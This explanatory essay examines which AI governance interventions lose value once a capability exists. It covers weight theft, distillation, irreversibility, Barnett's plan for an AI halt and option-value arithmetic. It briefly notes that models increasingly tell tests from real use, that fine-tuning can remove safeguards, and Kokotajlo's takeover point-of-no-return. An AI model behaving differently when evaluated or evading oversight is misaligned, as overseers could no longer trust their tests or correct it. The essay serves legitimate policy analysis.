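# Which AI governance interventions lose their value once a capability exists

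## How an AI capability is built and how it spreads

AI governance is the set of rules, tests, permissions, agreements and penalties that governments, companies and others use to try to influence how people build, release and use artificial intelligence. Most of these measures, or interventions, target a capability, which is something an AI system can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, whether or not anyone has used it for that yet. Timing matters much more for some interventions than for others. A government can refuse permission for a training run only before it starts, but it can fine a company long after the harm. Sorting interventions by timing requires some knowledge of the order in which developers build a capability and how it then spreads to others.

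Much of the debate concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped write, describes their development as a series of stages from data collection to monitoring after release. In practice, the stages overlap and developers move back and forth between them, but the order is still useful for reasoning because each stage depends on something an earlier one produced.

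### From chips to a finished model

Building an AI capability starts with chips and data. Developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, put the number of factories that make the most advanced chips in the dozens. The chips sit in data centres, which cost about $38 billion up front for each gigawatt of power they draw, according to *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to company figures compiled by Epoch AI. The data come largely from the internet, and workers clean and filter them before training. Developers can already shape a capability at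 this stage by leaving out examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

The next step is pre-training. The model is a neural network, made of simple processing nodes arranged in layers. Each connection between two nodes has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. For a language model, the training program gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what follows with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which is a file containing a very long list of weights. Developers don't write the model's abilities in by hand and can't yet identify them all by inspecting the weights, so they may find out what it can do only by trying it.

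A base model has broad knowledge but is not yet much of a product until post-training adjusts its weights further. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples from a particular field, such as radiology images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the outputs it prefers, based on human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Post-training used to be a modest addition to pre-training, but it has grown considerably since late 2024, and a model can now gain a capability during post-training, well after pre-training has finished.

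A developer can also interrupt this stage. According to OpenAI's August 2026 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and held back its largest planned run while it did smaller ones. The pause prevented further training but did not affect the weights OpenAI already had.

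Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for risk assessments both during development and after deployment. Unlike the other steps, a test changes nothing by itself, and its results are useful only if someone is still able and willing to stop. The results are also imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform on tests before release and how they behave in real use, and notes that models now more often distinguish between the two situations.

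The developer's own staff then start to use the model, which is called internal deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an episode from July 2026 in which some staff, using a model built to work on one problem for a long time, saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and later restored it in limited form. Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) reports that by then the model had already done mathematical work that led to the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The capability was therefore in use before any customer had access to it. A model in use inside a company may also help to build the next one. OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

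Most people use AI models through a hosted service. The weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, and users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. Astra, for example, went first to a limited set of organisations. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* lists a later, wider rollout to ChatGPT subscribers, through OpenAI's API and through Amazon's cloud. Every request passes through machines that the developer or its partner controls, so either can refuse it, record it or shut the service down.

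With an open-weight release, the developer gives up the ability to cut off access to the model, because anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 this way in July 2026, and seven hosting companies were soon offering it through a single marketplace, OpenRouter. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign an agreement with it before they use the model commercially, but this is only a legal condition, and Moonshot has no technical means of cutting off a host that breaks it.

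### Expensive to train, nearly free to copy

The largest training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023, according to Epoch AI estimates up to July 2026, which Dror Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*. A 2024 Epoch AI study attributed 47–67% of development costs to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and only 2–6% to energy.

A new capability costs even more to develop than these sums, because the final training run comes after a long search for the right method. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research.

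A copy costs none of this. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. Compare that with the file for Kimi K3, which holds 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, by the count that the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives. It would fit on a two-terabyte drive of the sort people buy for a home computer. The time to copy it is the file size in bits divided by the speed of the line:

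1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second ≈ 1,250 seconds

Copying K3's file takes about 21 minutes on a ten-gigabit connection and about three and a half hours on a one-gigabit connection. Astra's file may well be larger, but even at ten times the size it would copy in about three and a half hours over the faster connection.

Running the copy requires many GPUs. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes about twenty of them just to hold K3 in full. Most individuals do not own twenty H100s, but a mid-sized company can rent them. Cloud companies therefore have some control over who runs a model of this size, though far less than they have over who trains one.

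A capability also depends partly on what is added to the weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe several ways to improve a system without changing its base model. Its operator can give it more computing time per question. With one technique of this kind, a small open-weight model called Qwen3-4B matched o3-mini, a larger reasoning model. The operator can also give the model tools. Google DeepMind did this with Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. The operator may also have something the developer never had, such as classified data. Once people know how to build a set of tools, that knowledge spreads freely. A developer can therefore test a finished model honestly and still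 miss a capability that someone else adds a few months later.

### Leaving without a release

A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose its exclusive hold on a capability.

The simplest way for a capability to spread is theft, in which an intruder or employee copies the model's weights file without permission. The thief gets the complete model without having to train it, and can run it outside any monitoring. Barnett and colleagues write that once weights or key technical insights reach malicious actors, preventing their use "becomes very challenging". Because the owner still has the file, they may not notice the theft for some time.

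Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which passes on part of the teacher's capability. It doesn't require a break-in, because a paying customer of a hosted service can collect outputs by asking questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used answers from its reasoning model R1 to fine-tune another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, for a reported $10,000 or so. This figure doesn't show what an outsider starting from nothing would pay, because DeepSeek was distilling its own model and the figure excludes the cost of pre-training V3. Still, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Distillation requires a teacher that already has the capability, so it spreads frontier capabilities without directly advancing the frontier.

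In rediscovery, another group builds the capability itself, with nothing from the original developer except the knowledge that it can be done and perhaps some hints about how. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending suggests why this is cheaper the second time. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival who learns what works can avoid most of that spending.

It is hard to say how much each route contributes. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities in October 2026, but that lag could come from distillation, rediscovery or both. This matters for policy because the routes call for different defences. Better security for the weights file does nothing against distillation, which the developer has to counter by monitoring or limiting the outputs its customers collect. Neither measure prevents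 rediscovery, and slowing it would require restricting chips or research.

### Who can stop what

An order to stop is effective only if someone can carry it out. Regulators and courts usually don't control the machines, so they act through the people who do. This works as long as those people are few, known and within reach of the law. The table shows who has physical control at each step.

| Step | Who has physical control | What they can stop | What a regulator or court can order |
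|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data | Chip makers and their suppliers; owners of data | Shipments of chips; access to a dataset | Export limits; a ban on using certain data |
| Pre-training | Developer; cloud provider | The run, by ending the job or cutting the power | A permit for runs above a set amount of computation; a halt |
| Post-training | Developer; cloud provider | Further training, but not use of the existing base model | A halt; conditions on continuing |
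| Testing | Developer; outside testers, if it gives them access | The move to the next step, if the developer has agreed to wait | Tests before use or sale |
| Internal deployment | Developer | Access by staff and by automated agents | Reports, inspections, limits on use |
| Hosted service | Developer; cloud provider | A single request, an account or the whole service | Suspension of the service; changes to it |
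| Open-weight release | Developer until publication; then everyone with a copy | The upload; afterwards only their own copies and servers | A ban on publishing; afterwards, orders against particular hosts or users |

Chip makers have strong control over their chips until they sell them, and little afterwards. Barnett and colleagues judge that tracking shipments and imposing limits at data centres face no technological hurdle, while controls built into the chips do not yet exist even as working prototypes. Cloud providers keep control for longer because they rent out machines for both training and use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty ways to govern a model in use and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but none is adequate against a technically strong state that runs the model itself. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also remove its built-in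 safeguards, though a cloud platform's external limits may survive.

Users have the least power over a hosted service. They can decline to use it or report problems. Once a user downloads the weights, however, that user alone decides what happens to that copy.

Barnett and colleagues argue that regulating dangerous AI after it has been developed and deployed will require much more invasive measures and may be impossible. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that policymakers who act too early may choose ineffective or harmful measures. Whether to act early or wait should depend on the step, because the steps in building and spreading a capability differ in who can stop them and how hard they are to undo. We therefore need to know which step each intervention must precede.

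## When a capability exists, and when that cannot be undone

When people say it is too late to control a capability, they usually mean that it already exists, which can be true in three senses. People may know that it is possible, because someone has demonstrated it or explained convincingly how to build it. One developer may have a model with the capability, on machines that the developer controls. Or anyone may be able to get it, meaning that anyone who can pay for the hardware can run it without permission. A ChatGPT subscriber can use a capability but can't get it in this sense, because OpenAI can close the account.

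During 2026, advanced AI hacking capabilities spread from a few developers towards the public. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that two closed models from April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the think tank IAPS, predicted that such capabilities would not stay exclusive to Anthropic. The trade publication SC Media UK reported that by July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had passed Mythos Preview on a benchmark for exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October result in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, turned security fixes for six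 Firefox releases into working one-click exploits before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

An intervention can be too late in one of these senses but in time in another. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, planned to publish its weights, and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The change came too late to keep AI hacking capabilities from the public, because GLM-5.3 was already available to download, but in time to limit what the new release would add.

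Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that progress in downloadable models had overtaken the dispute about who should have access to Mythos. He is right if restricting access is meant to keep criminals from ever having the capability, but a restriction can also help by delaying them. AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the closed models first. Restricting one developer's model can't make that gap last, but lifting the restriction would end it immediately.

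The three senses don't have to start applying in order. A developer can publish a model's weights before anyone learns what the model can do with the right tools, and then anyone can get a capability that nobody knows about yet. A rule that takes effect only when a developer discovers a dangerous capability would do nothing in that case.

### What makes an event irreversible

In a literal sense, every event is irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and can never get that afternoon back. Sunstein suggests asking how much people would have to sacrifice to reverse an effect, which makes irreversibility a matter of degree. For AI governance, a workable definition of an irreversible event is a step that no available action can undo without an intolerable sacrifice.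 Whether a step qualifies depends on who is acting and how long they have. For example, a hospital that can't replace its software overnight might be able to do so in a year.

AI developments can become irreversible in several ways. The most familiar is copying, because once thousands of people have downloaded a file, nobody can collect every copy. Researchers who have learned a cheaper way to train a model also can't unlearn it. Some harm is permanent too. If a cyberattack on a hospital kills patients, neither deleting the model used in it nor compensating the families can undo the deaths.

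The remaining source is dependence, together with the political interests that grow up around it. Shutting down a service remains physically possible, but the businesses, voters and investors who rely on it may make every government unwilling to do so. Unlike the other three obstacles, this one can shrink if people prepare substitutes.

Irreversibility and severity are separate properties. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody thinks wisdom teeth need special protection. Publishing the weights of a small model that can only write short poems is also irreversible and harmless. An attack that closes a port for a week may be severe, but the port reopens. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) therefore proposes separate principles for irreversible harm and catastrophe. When a harm is irreversible and poorly understood, regulators should give something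 up to keep the option of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

Some steps are hard to reverse but not irreversible. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) draws this distinction for AI chips. Barnett thinks the wide spread of chips might be effectively irreversible. But if a state has put many chips in hidden facilities, other governments could still respond, given strong political support. A late intervention can still work against a step that is hard to reverse, though it takes more effort, but it fails against an irreversible one.

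### Five hard cases

If a developer trains a model and deletes every copy before anyone uses it, the developer no longer holds the capability, though its staff still know how to train the model again. Nobody else can be sure that every copy is gone. Barnett notes that frontier training keeps many copies of the weights on different chips and saves numerous intermediate versions. Even tamper-proof logs might not prove deletion, because someone could recover the weights through a side-channel attack, which infers data from physical signals such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, allows for such cases, noting that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough. Deletion may therefore satisfy the company's own board without reassuring a rival government.

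If a state steals the weights once and keeps them secret, the owner can't get that copy back, and a court order won't help because the thief is a government. But only two parties then have the capability. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread from a limited group, although they would struggle to verify that nobody had made more copies. Rules against publishing the weights and preparations for a later leak keep most of their value after such a theft.

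A developer can prevent further use of a hosted model by withdrawing it, because the weights never left the servers. Anthropic, for example, suspended Claude Fable 5 for all users in June 2026 and restored it weeks later, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But if a model was available for a week before its withdrawal, the developer can't undo what happened in that time. Customers may have saved enough outputs for distillation or used the model to break into something, and competitors have seen what it can do.

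Publishing a training method without weights makes the knowledge permanent, but anyone who wants the capability still has to gather the chips and pay for the training run. Controls on chips and large training runs therefore still work, unless the method undermines them. Barnett's example is distributed training, which spreads one run over many separate clusters. If it became good enough, a developer could train a dangerous model on clusters that were each too small for anyone to monitor.

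Finally, suppose hospitals have come to depend on an AI service. Its operator can switch it off in seconds, so reversal is technically easy, but patients would suffer that day. A regulator could reduce that harm by requiring hospitals to keep a fallback and rehearse using it. If the hospitals only need today's model to keep running, a government can still forbid the training of a more powerful one, and for this reason Barnett recommends that any restraint leave existing safe systems in use. But if they have signed contracts and built systems on the assumption that a better model will arrive next year, they will resist a training ban as well as a shutdown.

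### The closing window

*The Closing Window*, which Barnett presented at a workshop in 2026, applies this kind of reasoning to a whole system of control. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction from AI as a serious prospect. The paper examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided that the risks were unacceptable. It doesn't assume that they should restrain AI today.

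The plan that Barnett wants to keep possible relies on the difference between training a model and running it. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would defeat the limit, and check on one another. People could keep using existing models. The plan is feasible because the large clusters needed for training are hard to hide. A finished model runs on far fewer chips, so once a "catastrophically dangerous" one exists, governments would have to watch small clusters as well. The term covers any model that could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either.

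Barnett describes fifteen pathways by which governments could lose this option and rates how reversible each one is.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | Algorithmic progress; new methods, including longer running time per question | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
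| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can run and spread on their own | | |
| Politics | | Dependence and public support for AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and some depend on current technology. A reliable way to prove that a dangerous model had been deleted, for instance, would make its development easier to reverse. The pathways also worsen one another. For example, untracked chips matter more as training becomes more efficient, because each hidden cluster can do more.

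Algorithmic progress is the clearest case of knowledge that nobody can withdraw. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Take a model that needs 100,000 GPUs today. If the factor r stayed constant, the time until a single GPU could do the same training in the same number of days would be:

years = ln(100,000) ÷ ln(r)

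This gives about ten and a half years for r = 3 and under three years for r = 60. Neither figure is a forecast, since the rate may change and a single GPU may not have enough memory. Compute limits would fail well before that point, but we can't tell from these estimates whether that would take months or many years.

Barnett makes the same point about the other pathways. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to tell whether a system could drive AI research by itself, and nobody knows before training what a system will be able to do. Governments may therefore recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

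Kokotajlo's earlier *The date of AI Takeover* defines the point of no return as the day when people lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk, which could come years before any AI held political power. In one of his examples, weak AI systems earn so much money that slowing down becomes politically impossible. In another, AI persuasion tools damage public debate so badly that nobody listens to warnings. Neither would look like a catastrophe when it happened. Kokotajlo also allows that people may lose their influence gradually over several years, and may have begun to lose it already. In that case there is no single point of no return, and it is more useful to measure how fast each means of control is weakening.

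### Whether to act before the point is visible

Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for signals that may come too late. But nobody could see the point of no return in 2016 either, so the same reasoning would have justified restraint then and would justify it at any time in the future. The point may also have passed already without anyone noticing, in which case restraint would be futile.

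One can limit the argument to certain harms. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) reserves precaution for harm that spreads and ends in irreversible, widespread damage, and leaves local harm to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This rule excludes most technologies, but it doesn't help decide when to act on AI, because anyone who thinks AI poses this kind of harm could have thought so in 2016.

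Evidence about trends answers the objection better. A government that can't identify the point of no return can still estimate the probability, p, that it will pass before the next chance to decide. If acting now would preserve the option to restrain AI, it is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c, where L is the loss from giving up that option and c is the burden of acting. With L at 1,000 units, a measure with a burden of 1 unit needs p above 0.1%, while one with a burden of 200 units needs p above 20%. Barnett points to smuggled and legally exported chips, published work on distributed training, and companies racing to automate AI research. A government would have found far less of this evidence in 2016. The trends give reason to think p has risen, but they don't show that it has reached 20%.

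The cost, c, may also be irreversible. Sunstein's main caution about the precautionary principle is that acting and not acting often both risk irreversible losses, so a rule against risking them can forbid both. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* lists several such risks. Restraint may concentrate power, give authoritarian states an advantage, provoke a backlash, or let unused progress build up and then reach an unprepared society all at once. The essay still favours trying hard to put people in a position to restrain AI.

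Barnett recommends something close to that: tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor them, requiring companies to report capabilities, and starting diplomacy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for everything needed to carry out a halt, and argues that wanting one should be uncontroversial even among people who don't want to use it. The objection that the argument would justify restraint at any time has much less force against these steps, because a small p is enough to justify them. They do have drawbacks. For example, Barnett would limit direct chip sales to small buyers and require new chips to prove their location to work. Barnett and Scher also favour an eventual halt, so an opponent of a halt has some reason to worry about building the switch.

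The less demanding steps also protect some things much better than others. Most of Barnett's recommendations concern hardware and politics, where the table lists nothing as almost impossible to reverse. Reporting would help governments notice a dangerous model, but would not prevent anyone from training it. None of the recommendations slows algorithmic progress. Slowing it would mean restricting research, which is itself an act of restraint and needs a much stronger justification than the fact that nobody can see the point of no return.

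## How an intervention's value changes with time

A government that starts tracking AI chips a year late can still track every chip made from then on. But banning the publication of a model's weights a day after they are uploaded achieves almost nothing, at least for that model. Some interventions improve with delay, because people learn how to do them better.

### Three profiles

Some interventions, such as the ban on publication, work only by preventing a particular event and lose all their value when it happens. The ban is worth as much an hour before the upload as a month before, so its value gives a government no sign that time is running out.

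An agreement's value can change in the same way. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of a deal between the United States and China to share the gains from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), whichever country builds it first. Both might sign while neither knows which will build it first, because a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources is more attractive than a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has built it, that country no longer has a reason to sign.

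Other interventions lose their value gradually. Suppose a company has a closed model with advanced hacking capabilities, and open-weight models will match it in six months, a lag within the range AISI found. If the company restricts access from the first day, defenders get six months to prepare. If it waits four months, they get two months, and criminals will have been using the model in the meantime. Because each day's delay makes little difference, it is easy to keep putting the restriction off.

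The value of an intervention can also rise over time. A standard for testing whether a model deceives its developers can improve as researchers collect real examples of deception and learn which tests catch it. A committee that writes the standard before this evidence exists has to guess which tests will work.

The value of many interventions rises over time and then drops suddenly. A developer learns more from a safety test as the model nears its final form, but a test run after release can no longer prevent that release. The best time for the test is as late as possible while leaving time to act on the result.

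### Work that can wait

Toby Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* asked when an hour of work does the most to reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar permanent disaster. His main reason for delay was what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

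Ord also gives several reasons to start early. Correcting a wrong course helps more the sooner it happens, and so does training, because people have longer to use what they learned. Work that attracts more workers or money can multiply. He suggests that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of labour later. Some projects must be done in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so adding workers at the end doesn't help much. He was least certain about this effect.

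These effects depend on how much time is left. Ord assumed, based on a survey of experts, that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Money invested at a real return of 3% roughly doubles in 25 years but grows by only 16% in five. With a shorter horizon, slow growth is worth less and nearsightedness is less of a problem. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the evidence can't settle when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a range of dates without waiting for certainty.

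Better AI might eventually do some of the work itself. Forethought accepts, for some tasks, the objection that people should make superintelligence safe and leave most other problems for it to solve. For instance, if AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, searching for drugs by hand today will make little difference once it does. Forethought also sees limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which it expects to come late.

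The plan fails when a problem arises before the AI that could solve it. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then also control whatever more powerful AI came next. The plan also fails when the opportunity to act closes early, as with the agreement between the United States and China, or when the slow part of the work has to be done by people. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence wouldn't necessarily shorten the negotiations much.

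### The timing condition

An intervention that is supposed to prevent an event has to meet a timing condition:

time to detect + time to decide + time to execute < time remaining before the deadline event

The deadline event is the event after which the intervention loses most or all of its value. The left side is the lead time, and both sides measure time from when the problem begins, which may be well before anyone notices it.

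Nuclear inspectors have used this kind of reasoning since the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its stated objective is "timely detection", and what counts as timely depends on how fast a state could turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) compares the agency's estimates of this conversion time with its detection goals.

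| Diverted material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A state that diverted metal could finish making bomb parts about three weeks before inspectors were due to notice. Cochran thought the estimate of 7–10 days to make the parts was reasonable, since by his reckoning Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. He also argued that faster detection wouldn't be enough, because even if inspectors noticed the diversion immediately, ten days would be too short for the agency's staff to report to its board and for the board to report to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomacy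 to work.

The estimates assume that a state has every facility in place and has already built and tested the rest of the bomb. Most states would need longer. The IAEA also lists deterrence as an objective, reasoning that a state may not try to build a bomb if it expects inspectors to catch it. Inspections that come too late to stop a bomb may therefore still discourage a government from starting one, if it fears the consequences.

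The same arithmetic applies to AI, sometimes over much shorter periods. A thief with a fast connection could copy a model file as large as Kimi K3's in about 21 minutes. If the developer's security team gets an alert after five minutes and then spends half an hour finding a manager who can authorise a shutdown, the thief will already have the whole file. A system that automatically cuts off unusually large transfers could stop the copy, because the company has authorised the cutoff in advance.

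### What it is worth to wait

In the 1970s, economists worked out why it can be better to wait before doing something irreversible. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) shows that the case for postponing irreversible development is stronger if planners will learn more about its consequences in the meantime. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) discusses a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. It proves that planners who replace an uncertain outcome with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

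Economists call the missing quantity quasi-option value, or often just option value. It is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD notes that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

Suppose a developer can release a model now or one period later. Release brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. With probability 0.1, the model also causes harm of 150 in the second period. Everyone learns at the end of the first period whether it will.

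| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, irreversibly | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 | 5 |
| Wait, and release only if harmless | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Release now, and withdraw if harmful | 10 + 0.9 × 10 | 19 |

Waiting is better than an irreversible release, even though the release has a positive expected value. Waiting gives up 10 in the first period, but it avoids a one-in-ten chance of a net loss of 140 in the second, an expected loss of 14.

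A developer who ignored future learning would wrongly choose to release the model immediately. Release in the second period is worth 10 − 15 = −5 on average, so the developer would assume that a model held back now would stay unreleased, and would value waiting at 0 and immediate release at 5. Accounting for learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 9, and this increase is the option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing it with the net advantage of waiting, which is only 4 here and can be negative. For example, if the first period's benefit were 15 instead of 10, immediate release would be worth 10, more than the 9 from waiting.

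The result also changes if only release can reveal the truth. A developer who waits then knows no more in the second period than in the first, and still shouldn't release. Waiting is therefore worth 0, so it is better to release now, which is worth 5. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and give the example of oil companies having to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast. They think dependent learning is less common for environmental damage, which scientists can usually study without going ahead with the development.

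AI involves both kinds of learning. A developer can test a model for known hacking skills before release, but may discover some uses only when many people try it. If testing had a probability q of revealing the truth during the wait, waiting would be worth 9q, which is more than irreversible release when q is above about 56%. If the developer could instead release the model to a tenth of its users, learn the truth from them and withdraw it if necessary, the value would be 1 + 9 = 10, slightly more than the 9 from waiting for a perfect test.

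A release that the developer can withdraw is by far the best choice in the table, but only on the assumption that withdrawal always works. If it works with probability w, the value falls to 19 − 14 × (1 − w), which still beats waiting if w is above 29%. If the possible harm is 1,500 instead of 150, w has to be above 93%. A developer relying on withdrawal therefore needs to know whether it can meet the timing condition, and the confidence it needs rises quickly with the size of the harm.

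### Collingridge's dilemma

In the example, the developer learns the truth while it can still choose. David Collingridge, who studied the governance of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that societies usually learn too late. Based on the reconstruction in Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, his argument runs roughly as follows:

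1. People can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about the harms and can still change the technology.
2. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't know enough about its harms to justify doing so.
3. Once a technology is established, people know its harms but can change it only slowly and at great expense.
4. A technology is always either new or established.

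So people are never in a good position to control a technology. Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the leaded petrol. By the time he was writing, the problems were obvious, but societies depended on cars.

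The easiest claim to attack is that a technology is always either new or established, since, as Croy points out, knowledge comes by degrees. People in 1990 had decades of experience with cars, so they could predict the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could predict the effects of the car. Similarly, a government can know that criminals will use a model that is good at hacking without knowing everything about AI.

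In one respect, however, the claim about established technologies is too mild for AI. Collingridge described a technology as getting gradually harder to change as other technologies and interests grow up around it, but a rich and determined country could still replace its cars. Publishing a model's weights is sudden and irreversible, because no amount of money will bring back the copies.

Collingridge responded to the dilemma by recommending what he called corrigible decisions, meaning ones whose mistakes people can discover quickly and fix cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers often cite the dilemma and neglect most of his advice, which included keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend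 on it without predicting how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said was impossible. The threshold for w above shows why some prediction is unavoidable, because a developer can't say whether a 50% chance of successful withdrawal is good enough without some idea of the possible harm.

### The case against acting early

Early rules may be wrong. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Their AI example is SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1, one of the best reasoning models of the time. Winter and Bullock say this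 would have made the threshold more or less obsolete, which seems too strong, since the bill would still have covered the largest training runs. But it would have missed an important model, and the legislature would have needed to pass a new bill to fix that.

Delay also harms people. Winter and Bullock repeat the argument that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. Delaying AI could do similar harm if AI speeds up medicine. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In the worked example, the first-period benefit of 10 stands for losses like these, and it is easy to underestimate because nobody knows in advance who would have benefited.

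Governments may later misuse the powers they are given, which can be a reason to delay an intervention. Winter and Bullock cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. In their view, the government appears to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for lawful positions in a contract negotiation. They add that one might want a government to have these same powers in a real emergency. The risk of misuse can also favour acting early. Forethought argues that limits on anyone's ability to seize power should come early, because once people know they stand to gain that power, they will resist the limits.

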